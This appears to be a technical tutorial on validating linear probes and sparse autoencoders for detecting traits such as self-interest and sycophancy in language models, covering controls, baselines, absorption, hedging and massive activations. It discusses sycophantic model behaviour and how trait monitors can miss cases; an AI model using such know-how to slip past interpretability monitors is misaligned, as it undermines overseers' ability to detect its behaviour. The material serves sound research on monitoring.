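A probe's score on its own training examples can be perfect even when there is nothing to learn. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. Take n points in d dimensions, and assume that they are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. There are 2ⁿ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number that a linear probe can fit perfectly is:

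2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the result in this form, for probes with a constant b as well as a direction.

Cover's proof adds the points one at a time. If some boundary that fits the existing labels can pass exactly through the new point, shifting it slightly can give that point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the existing labels determine the new point's label. In a plane, a straight line can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. In general, a probe can fit every labelling of n points in d dimensions when n is at most d + 1, and exactly half of them when n is 2(d + 1).

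The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 2,304 dimensions. A linear probe on it can therefore fit any labelling of up to 2,305 examples in general position, and half of all possible labellings of 4,610. With 500 such examples, a probe can perfectly fit any of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible labellings, including labels assigned by tossing a coin.

The same result means that perfect training accuracy does not determine how a probe will classify a new response. A probe can also fit any labelling of 501 points, so if one new response is added to the 500, one probe that fits the training set perfectly will classify it as selfish and another will classify it as unselfish. The penalty on the weights determines which of these probes is learned.

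Real activations are rarely in general position, especially when the prompts share a template. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extended Cover's count to such data in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. They found that the number of examples beyond which a linear probe can't fit most labellings depends on how many dimensions the data span, not on the dimension of the whole space. If the activations from a set of templated prompts all lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, that number would be about 100 instead of about 4,600. A researcher can test a particular dataset by assigning random labels and trying to fit a probe to them.

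A held-out test set exposes this sort of memorisation, since a probe trained on coin-toss labels gets about half of the new examples right. It does not expose a confound, because a word or format that predicts the label in the training set usually predicts it in the test set too.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples and reruns the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty, to measure how well a probe can score by chance. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of scores to compare with the real score. If the shuffled scores average well above 50%, the procedure has a flaw, such as choosing the layer on the test set.

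Passing the shuffled-label control shows only that the activations are reliably related to the labels. A probe that detects the instruction "You are selfish" passes easily, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with the instruction as well as with selfishness.

Shuffling labels only within groups of similar examples is a more informative control than shuffling them across the whole dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones would yield a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these shuffled controls in all 50 cases, by an average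 AUC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a self-interest probe, a researcher can shuffle labels within each game, which preserves any difference between games in how often the model is selfish.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a stricter comparison. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an earlier language model, and classified each word into one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

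| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The neural network was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points more accurate on the meaningless task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a great deal. Restricting it to rank 10, so that it used only ten combinations of coordinates, barely reduced its accuracy and raised its selectivity.

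Other researchers have disputed the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unnatural and best solved by pure memorisation, because each word always has the same tag, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method scored 74.5% on them, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, and the paper reports that it does not require the careful tuning that selectivity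 does.

To check a trait probe, the researcher can assign each scenario a random label, shared by all its variants, and train a second probe on these labels. If the second probe predicts them on held-out examples, it is recognising scenarios, and the trait probe could be doing the same.

A trait probe can have high selectivity because it detects a prompt format rather than the trait. Such a probe can predict the real labels perfectly and the random ones poorly. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is too generous for traits.

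### Classifiers that see only the text

A direct way to test for word-based cues is to train a classifier on the text instead of the activations. The usual classifier is a logistic regression on each text's word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most texts (TF-IDF). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained four such classifiers on the same splits as its probes, one each on single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. It compared its probes with the best of the four.

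*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this a rule, treating a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. By that rule, the result for Bollepally and colleagues' emotion probe is modest. The probe reached 63.6%, compared with 54.6% for a word-count classifier and 10% for guessing. Word counts alone therefore account for about five sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing. The remaining nine points amount to 72 of the 800 test descriptions.

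Word-count classifiers do even better on some safety-related properties. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), they detected toxic text and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.98. Their AUC for toxicity rose from 0.84 with 500 labelled examples to 0.90 with about 5,000, so a baseline trained on too little data can easily make a probe look better by comparison. For a fair comparison, the text classifier needs at least as many training examples as the probe.

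A probe can beat word counts without detecting the trait, because the activations also hold word order, grammar and topic. *Represented but misread* adds a probe trained on the average of the tokens' input embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. A separate text-embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one vector, is an even harder baseline to beat. If this baseline does as well as the probe, the researcher has no evidence that the probe found anything particular to the model under study.

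If the probe and the text classifier tie, this dataset can't be used to separate the trait from the wording. The model may still have the trait, since real selfishness may well show in the wording. Separating the two requires a dataset on which the text classifier fails. The set of 32 examples with plans called Teal and Amber should work, because a linear classifier on word counts cannot combine the chosen plan with its payoff.

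### Probes on an untrained model

A network with random weights passes on a lot of information about its input. Training the same probe on such a network shows how much of the score depends on what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang used an untrained network that received ELMo's vectors for individual words. A linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second layer.

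Selectivity suggests that ELMo's second layer had learned something about parts of speech, even though probe accuracy alone does not. It was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Words were easier to recognise in the untrained network, so the probe there probably relied on word identity, whereas the probe on ELMo had to rely more on what the layer had computed from context. Equal accuracy on trained and untrained activations is therefore no evidence of a learned feature, but it doesn't rule one out. Higher accuracy on trained activations shows that the model has learned something that helps to predict the labels, which could be the trait, the topic or the tone.

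### Keeping scenarios and situations apart

Trait datasets usually contain many versions of each scenario, with the names, amounts or order of options changed. Suppose a dataset has 50 scenarios with ten versions each, and the researcher puts a random fifth of the examples in the test set. The chance that a given test example has no other version of its scenario in the training set is less than one in two million. A probe on 2,304-dimensional activations can easily memorise the 400 training examples and then label the test examples by their resemblance to them.

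A grouped split assigns all versions of a scenario to the same side. The grouping has to apply inside cross-validation as well, or the researcher will choose a penalty that favours memorisation. *Represented but misread* groups its examples at both stages. It also measured a smaller leak, which arose because standardisation and a rotation of the coordinates used the whole training set before the inner cross-validation. Separating the data strictly changed a measure of how well the probe told the classes apart by only −0.03 on average. Such leaks are worth fixing, but having versions of the same scenario on both sides of a split is usually a much bigger problem, because those versions carry information about the labels.

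Grouped splits do not remove cues that all the scenarios share. If every scenario is a Dictator Game, the probe can learn to associate large numbers after "I keep" with selfishness, and it will succeed on any new Dictator Game. Leave-one-situation-out testing addresses this by training the probe on all but one type of situation, testing it on the type left out, and repeating this for each type. The situations might be the Dictator Game, payments into a common fund and credit for a joint project.

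The researcher should report the result for each situation, since an average of 0.75 could mean 0.75 everywhere or near-perfect scores in half the situations and chance-level scores in the rest. Five situations provide only five tests of whether the probe generalizes, however many responses each contains. If the same person wrote every situation, or the same judge supplied all the labels, the probe could still be relying on that person's or judge's habits.

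### Transfer to another dataset

A dataset that someone else built, with different prompts and a different way of assigning labels, removes many of those habits. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built two datasets of their own to find out whether one direction covers two forms of sycophancy. In the factual form, the model first corrects a user's false claim and then gives in when the user pushes back. In the opinion form, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's view. Each dataset had 1,000 conversations, half of them sycophantic, with the same ten pushback phrases and matched average lengths. A language model assigned the labels, and a person agreed with 88% of a sample. These are the AUCs:

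| Model | Trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

All four probes score very well on the kind of data they were trained on. In Gemma they also transfer well, but in Llama the factual probe does little better than guessing on opinions. Baez and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the two forms more separately than Gemma does. The Llama probes may also rely on cues specific to each dataset, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that subtle differences probably remain despite their controls.

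A probe trained on a mixture of both datasets scored 0.92 on each in Llama. This doesn't show that a single direction underlies both datasets, because a linear probe has enough dimensions to combine two separate cues. Evidence for a shared direction requires training on one dataset and testing on another.

A probe's ranking of true and false statements can even reverse on a new dataset. Marks and Tegmark had one dataset of statements that one number is larger than another, and one of statements that it is smaller. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, so a probe trained on the first would rank the second backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along a common direction. The smaller model may represent a feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For statements about cities,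 Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as an example of such a feature. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Training on statements together with their negations removes that correlation.

If a probe transfers well to a second dataset, that is strong evidence that it doesn't rely on cues peculiar to the first, but the two datasets can still share a confound. The text classifier should therefore be tested on the second dataset too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained both its probes and its text classifiers on 450 prompts, then tested them on 2,474 prompts from other collections. If a classifier based on word counts transfers as well as the probe, the two datasets probably share vocabulary.

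### Removing a known confound

When a researcher already suspects a confound, such as response length, one option is to remove it from the activations and train the probe again. If the confound lies along a known direction u of length 1, the calculation is:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

The researcher fits a regression that predicts each activation from the confounds and keeps only the residual, the part that the regression can't predict.

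Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used residuals to challenge the idea that language models have distinct internal states for different types of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations, for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation, and it passed a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles of the labels.

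A probe for reasoning type was 100% accurate, but every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. A probe for the source of the question was equally accurate, because the two sets of labels were identical. The benchmarks differ in topic, style and layout, and αNLI has two answer options while the others have four. The probe remained nearly perfect when the data was restricted to the two four-option benchmarks, so the number of options was not the only cue. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the effects of source, number of options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

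The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Each benchmark contains only one type of reasoning, so removing the source also removes the type. The regression subtracts each benchmark's average activation, which leaves all three classes with practically the same mean, so logistic regression cannot tell them apart. The result would have been the same even if the model had perfectly distinct states for deduction, induction and abduction. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the step may remove genuine signal and that a milder version would leave the source in. One of their smaller results is also puzzling. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options, but it could reach 66.7% by recognising every αNLI question and assigning all the others to one benchmark.

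They also found that the model's written reasoning matched a description of the intended type in 42.5% of cases, not far above chance. Steering towards a type of reasoning did not significantly outperform steering in random directions, though this test used at most 15 questions. Together with the identical labels, these results justify saying that the 100% accuracy is no evidence of separate reasoning states, but they do not show that such states are absent.

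Removing a confound is informative only if the confound varies within each class. Response length usually does, so a researcher can regress it out of a self-interest dataset and see what is left. This may also remove some of the trait if selfishness makes responses shorter, and the regression removes only linear traces of length. Another option is to compare examples that match on the confound. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and analysed each group separately. They found that a probe trained on the pooled prompts would largely have reflected differences in answers and lengths. If a confound matches the label perfectly, as in the reasoning study, only new data can separate the two.

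### An invented self-interest probe

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A team has 500 responses, half of them self-interested, from 50 scenarios with ten versions each. The scenarios cover five situations. The team trains a logistic probe on activations with 2,304 dimensions and a word-count classifier on the same text:

| Test (all numbers invented) | Probe AUC | Text classifier AUC |
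|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Random split, shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Split by scenario | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Split by scenario, untrained model | 0.80 | – |
| Leave one situation out, average of five | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Leave one situation out, response length removed | 0.69 | – |
| Another team's dataset | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The shuffled-label control shows that the probe's score of 0.97 is not due to chance. Keeping all versions of a scenario on the same side of the train/test split lowers the score to 0.88, so part of the original score came from recognising scenarios seen in training. On the same split, a classifier using only word counts scores 0.82, and a probe on the untrained model scores 0.80. Most of the remaining performance is therefore available from the wording, and the model's training adds only a little that helps predict the labels.

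The drop to 0.74 means that part of the score depended on training the probe on the same type of situation. The probe scores 0.86 on the Dictator Game, 0.84 on payments into a common fund and 0.81 on a salary negotiation, but only 0.67 on sharing credit for a project and 0.52 on deciding who works over a holiday. It does best in the situations that involve money, so it may be detecting large sums that the speaker keeps. Removing response length lowers the score by another 0.05. Length contributed at most that much as a linear cue, because some of the lost score may have come from the trait itself.

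The other team's dataset has 200 responses, labelled by payoff. At that size, an AUC of 0.61 has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the probe is probably better than guessing but no better than word counts. The low score could mean that the model has no general representation of self-interest or that the probe found the wrong direction. The team can check by training a fresh probe on part of the new dataset and testing it on the rest, with all responses from a scenario kept in the same part. If the fresh probe scores 0.90 and the text classifier stays near 0.60, the activations contain information about the new labels that the original direction misses. If the fresh probe also scores about 0.60, the information may be absent, may not be encoded linearly, or may take more than 200 examples to find.

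## Training a sparse autoencoder and labelling its latents

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels and then try to work out what each latent represents, whereas they train a linear probe on examples already labelled for a chosen trait. The training objective trains the SAE to reconstruct each activation from a few directions, and it does not favour directions that represent traits over directions that represent other features, such as punctuation.

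### Encoder, code and decoder

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc works like a linear probe and gives one latent a score. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the sparse code z. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results, so x̂ has the same form as the weighted sum of features in the linear representation hypothesis.

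In the original design, σ is a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the total latent activity. Training could avoid the penalty by making the values in z tiny and the decoder directions very long. To prevent this, Templeton and colleagues multiplied each value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, while other researchers fix every direction's length at 1.

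### Four latents by hand

As an example, suppose a two-dimensional activation is x = (2, 0.5) and an SAE has four latents with decoder directions "money" (1, 0), "generosity" (0, 1), "French" (−1, 0) and "law" (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions, b_dec is zero, and each entry of b_enc is −0.2.

Projecting x onto the four directions gives 2, 0.5, −2 and −0.5. Adding b_enc gives 1.8, 0.3, −2.2 and −0.7, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the code (1.8, 0.3, 0, 0). The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.3), which is 0.2 below x in each coordinate, for a squared error of 0.08.

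Without the −0.2, the reconstruction would be perfect. But if λ is 0.4, the code that gives a perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.00, while the code with the −0.2 has a loss of 0.08 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.92. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the code that understates both features. "Money" loses a tenth of its strength and "generosity" loses two fifths, because the L1 penalty removes a larger fraction of a weak feature's strength.

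Newer designs limit the number of active latents without shrinking their values. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a score in full if it exceeds a threshold, which training can set separately for each latent. On the same activation, with b_enc now at zero, the results are:

| Method | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | (1.8, 0.3, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0.3) | 0.08 |
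| TopK, k = 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.4 | (2, 0.5, 0, 0) | (2, 0.5) | 0 |

If TopK keeps only one latent per token, it loses "generosity" altogether. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of latents per token across a batch, so complicated tokens can use more. Suppose the average is one and the batch contains a second activation, (0.1, 0.3). The two highest scores in the batch are 2 and 0.5, both from the first token, so that token keeps both latents and the second keeps none. After training, researchers replace this rule with a fixed threshold so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

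A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss instead. It sums the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents, for example the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so training tends to put general concepts in the early latents.

### Measuring the result

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activations, or 4/2 = 2 in the example. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

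explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations and still miss most of the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. SAEBench, a standard set of tests, also measures other properties, such as how well latents detect concepts. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found two of its measures too unreliable to use and the others noisier than researchers assume.

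A latent is called dead if it never activates over a long stretch of text, typically 10 million tokens. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary of one million and 65% in a dictionary of 34 million. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adds a loss term that revives dead latents by training them to predict the part of the activation that the other latents missed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that some latents counted as dead do activate occasionally. A latent for a very rare behaviour could therefore be among them.

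Even a large SAE can lack latents for concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. So if a researcher finds no latent for altruism, the model may still represent it.

### A realistic training run

Korznikov and colleagues give a full recipe for their SAEs:

| Setting | Value |
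|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream at layer 12 of 26 |
| Text | 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages |
| Context length | 512 tokens |
| Dictionary | 73,728 latents, an expansion factor of 32 |
| L0 | 80, 115, 160, 225 or 320, with a separate SAE for each |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.0002 |
| Batch size | 4,098 activations |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU for about 12 hours per SAE |

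The language model processes the text, and its layer-12 activations become the training data. At this batch size, 500 million tokens give about 122,000 updates. The encoder and decoder for this one layer have about 340 million weights in total. At an L0 of 160, each token activates about 0.2% of the dictionary. The fully trained SAEs explained about 85% of the variance.

The choice of training text affects which trait-related latents a sparse autoencoder learns. Web pages contain many stories about selfish people and very few transcripts of a model playing the Dictator Game, so an autoencoder trained on them is more likely to learn a latent for the topic of selfishness than for the model's own disposition to act selfishly.

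### From a latent to a label

A trained SAE gives its latents numbers, not names. With tens of thousands of them, researchers usually leave the naming to language models:

1. They run the SAE over a large body of text and record where each latent is active.
2. They show a language model, the explainer, the passages with the strongest activations and ask for a short description of what they share.
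3. They show a scorer, which can be the same model, the description and some new passages. The scorer has to predict where the latent is active.

The prediction task depends on the scoring method. In simulation, the scorer estimates the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a latent described as words for the tight end position in American football. The marked words "tight end" in one passage fit this description, but "about" and "men" in another don't.

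These scores are noisy for individual latents. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored about 250 latents in each of two models while changing the text, the random draw of passages, the explainer or the wording of the description. In the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. In simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable method overall, and fuzzing scores changed even when the description was only reworded. A researcher who picks an "altruism" latent for its high score on one draw may therefore find that it doesn't score highly on the next.

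A scorer can also do well without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents. Passages that did not activate the latent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 in those that did. A rule that only counted marked tokens, and was given the count for non-activating passages, reached 96.9% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that had read the labels reached 83.8%.

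The language models were not necessarily counting marks. Only one of the original scorers was available for retesting, and its accuracy barely changed when Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks. In another test, a scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it was given the right label and at 0.01 when it was given another latent's label. The labels do carry information, but a score of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score.

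### Why the top passages mislead

A latent's strongest activations are a small and unusual sample of all its activations. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. Another latent, for transport infrastructure, was weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put things through. They point out that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. This justifies using a label to interpret strong activations, but a researcher who counts how often an "altruism" latent is active during a game will mostly be counting weak ones.

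The remedy is to sample passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, drew five passages from each of four bands of activation strength for all 16,384 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Three experts used the passages to judge labels written by three language models. The experts classed 45–51% of the latents as well explained and nearly as many as noisy, meaning the passages had no coherent pattern. These totals are rough because each expert inspected only about a hundred latents closely, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Among 233 latents with more careful reference labels, a rule based only on automatic scores classed 58% of the noisy ones as well explained.

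Some researchers propose evaluating latents without written labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) counts a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell passages that activate it from passages that don't. The latent is then judged separately from the quality of the explainer's writing, but anyone who claims to have found an altruism latent still has to put that claim into words.

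### A latent labelled "altruism"

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, has an entry for latent 22870 of an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o-mini labelled the latent "concepts related to the social dynamics of altruism and self-interest". A search for trait latents would find it immediately.

The rest of the entry gives the label little support. The latent's direction most strongly promotes the output words "slightest", "same", "smallest" and "highest", followed by others such as "wearer", "entirety" and "weakest". Nearly all of these words commonly follow "the", and hardly any concern altruism. The latent is active on 0.6% of tokens, which seems high for a subject as narrow as altruism. Neuronpedia lists no activating passages and no score for the label.

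One explanation is that the latent helps to predict a certain kind of word after "the", and that the passages GPT-4o-mini saw happened to discuss how people treat one another. The promoted words can't confirm this, because they show what the latent adds to the output, not what activates it. The label is therefore a hypothesis, which a researcher would test by collecting passages from every level of activation and checking whether the latent is active on "not the slightest doubt" in a text unrelated to how people treat one another, such as one about plumbing. A label that passes this test may still fail on counterexamples written to disprove it, or fail to predict what steering with the latent does.

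### Splitting and absorption

A latent's label can also be misleading because of how the SAE divides the model's features. In splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A "selfishness" latent might split into latents for hoarding money, taking credit and jumping queues. Each would be a reasonable latent, but removing only the one for hoarding money would leave most of the model's representation of selfishness in place.

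Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that was active on words beginning with "s", but not on "short". A latent for "short" was active on that word instead, and its direction included part of the direction for "starts with S". Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The "short" latent had absorbed the first-letter information, leaving the main latent with an exception missing from its label. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested.

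The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one feature always comes with another. Suppose every text about bribery is also about selfishness, and selfishness and bribery have directions s and b, at right angles and of length 1. If each feature has its own latent, the L1 penalty for representing s + b is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reproduce s + b exactly with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The SAE reduces the penalty by using this combined latent for texts about bribery and leaving the "selfishness" latent inactive on those texts, so someone monitoring the "selfishness" latent would miss them.

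Checking labels one at a time does not reveal when a latent fails to activate on a word that fits its label. An expert in Kim and colleagues' study found such a case by comparing two latents side by side. One was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated only the other latent. Each latent's label was accurate for the passages that activated it.

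### Hedging and the wrong L0

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but a small dictionary has a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features. The second feature occurred in a fifth of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The latent mixed some of the second feature into the first, because doing so reduced the average reconstruction error. If greedy characters usually talk about money and the dictionary has no room for a "money" latent, the "greed" latent will contain some of the money direction, and an invoice may activate it. If greedy characters seldom say thank you, the latent may also have a negative component along the gratitude direction.

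Hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B was measured by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new ones. The shift was much larger in narrow SAEs but was still present with 65,536 latents. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their early latents must reconstruct activations without the later, more specific ones. But the early groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge more.

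An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, a trained SAE mixed correlated features and reached a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE given the true directions. When L0 is too low, training therefore moves the SAE away from the true directions, and comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 would favour the wrong one. SAEs with too high an L0 also mixed features, though many of their latents remained correct.

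In such an SAE, a "generosity" latent could have positive components for charity, religion and family, and a negative component for contract law. Steering with it would push the model toward the first three and away from contract law, all at once.

For real models, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, which rises when the same features are mixed into more than one latent. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents also classified text best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. The best value may also depend on the feature. In the absorption study, first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest at an L0 of roughly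 25 to 100. A researcher looking for trait latents should therefore compare SAEs with several values of L0.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first in the text. These massive activations serve the model's attention mechanism and can be mostly independent of the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied their effect in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for 70–99.9% of the total variance.

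A dominant direction in the activations inflates explained variance. If that direction holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but explains only 70% of the rest still explains 99.7% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. One would expect most of what the model represents about a text, including any traits, to lie outside that direction.

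Massive activations also distort the choice of important latents. For most models, Delisle and Tan trained five TopK SAEs with different random starting points and data orders. They measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicted the next token when that latent was set to zero. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

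An SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of latents. Each latent in such a set points partly along that direction and partly elsewhere, and the other parts cancel out. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and disturbs the model's predictions, so the latent looks important. Someone who ranks latents by how much their removal changes gifts in the Dictator Game could easily rank one of these first and label it an altruism latent.

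The size of the problem depends on the model and on how the SAE enforces sparsity. This table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run:

| Model | Variance along dominant direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 97 |
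| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 97 |

The L1 penalty helps because it grows with activation size, and a latent that points only partly along the dominant direction needs a larger activation to contribute the same amount. TopK does not penalize activation size. Gemma-2-2B, the model in the training recipe above, is largely unaffected.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. This raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the seven affected models. For an existing SAE, they exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of the active latents and works about as well. It also made the selected latents more useful for changing behaviour.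 In a test of switching models between "is" and "are", success rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

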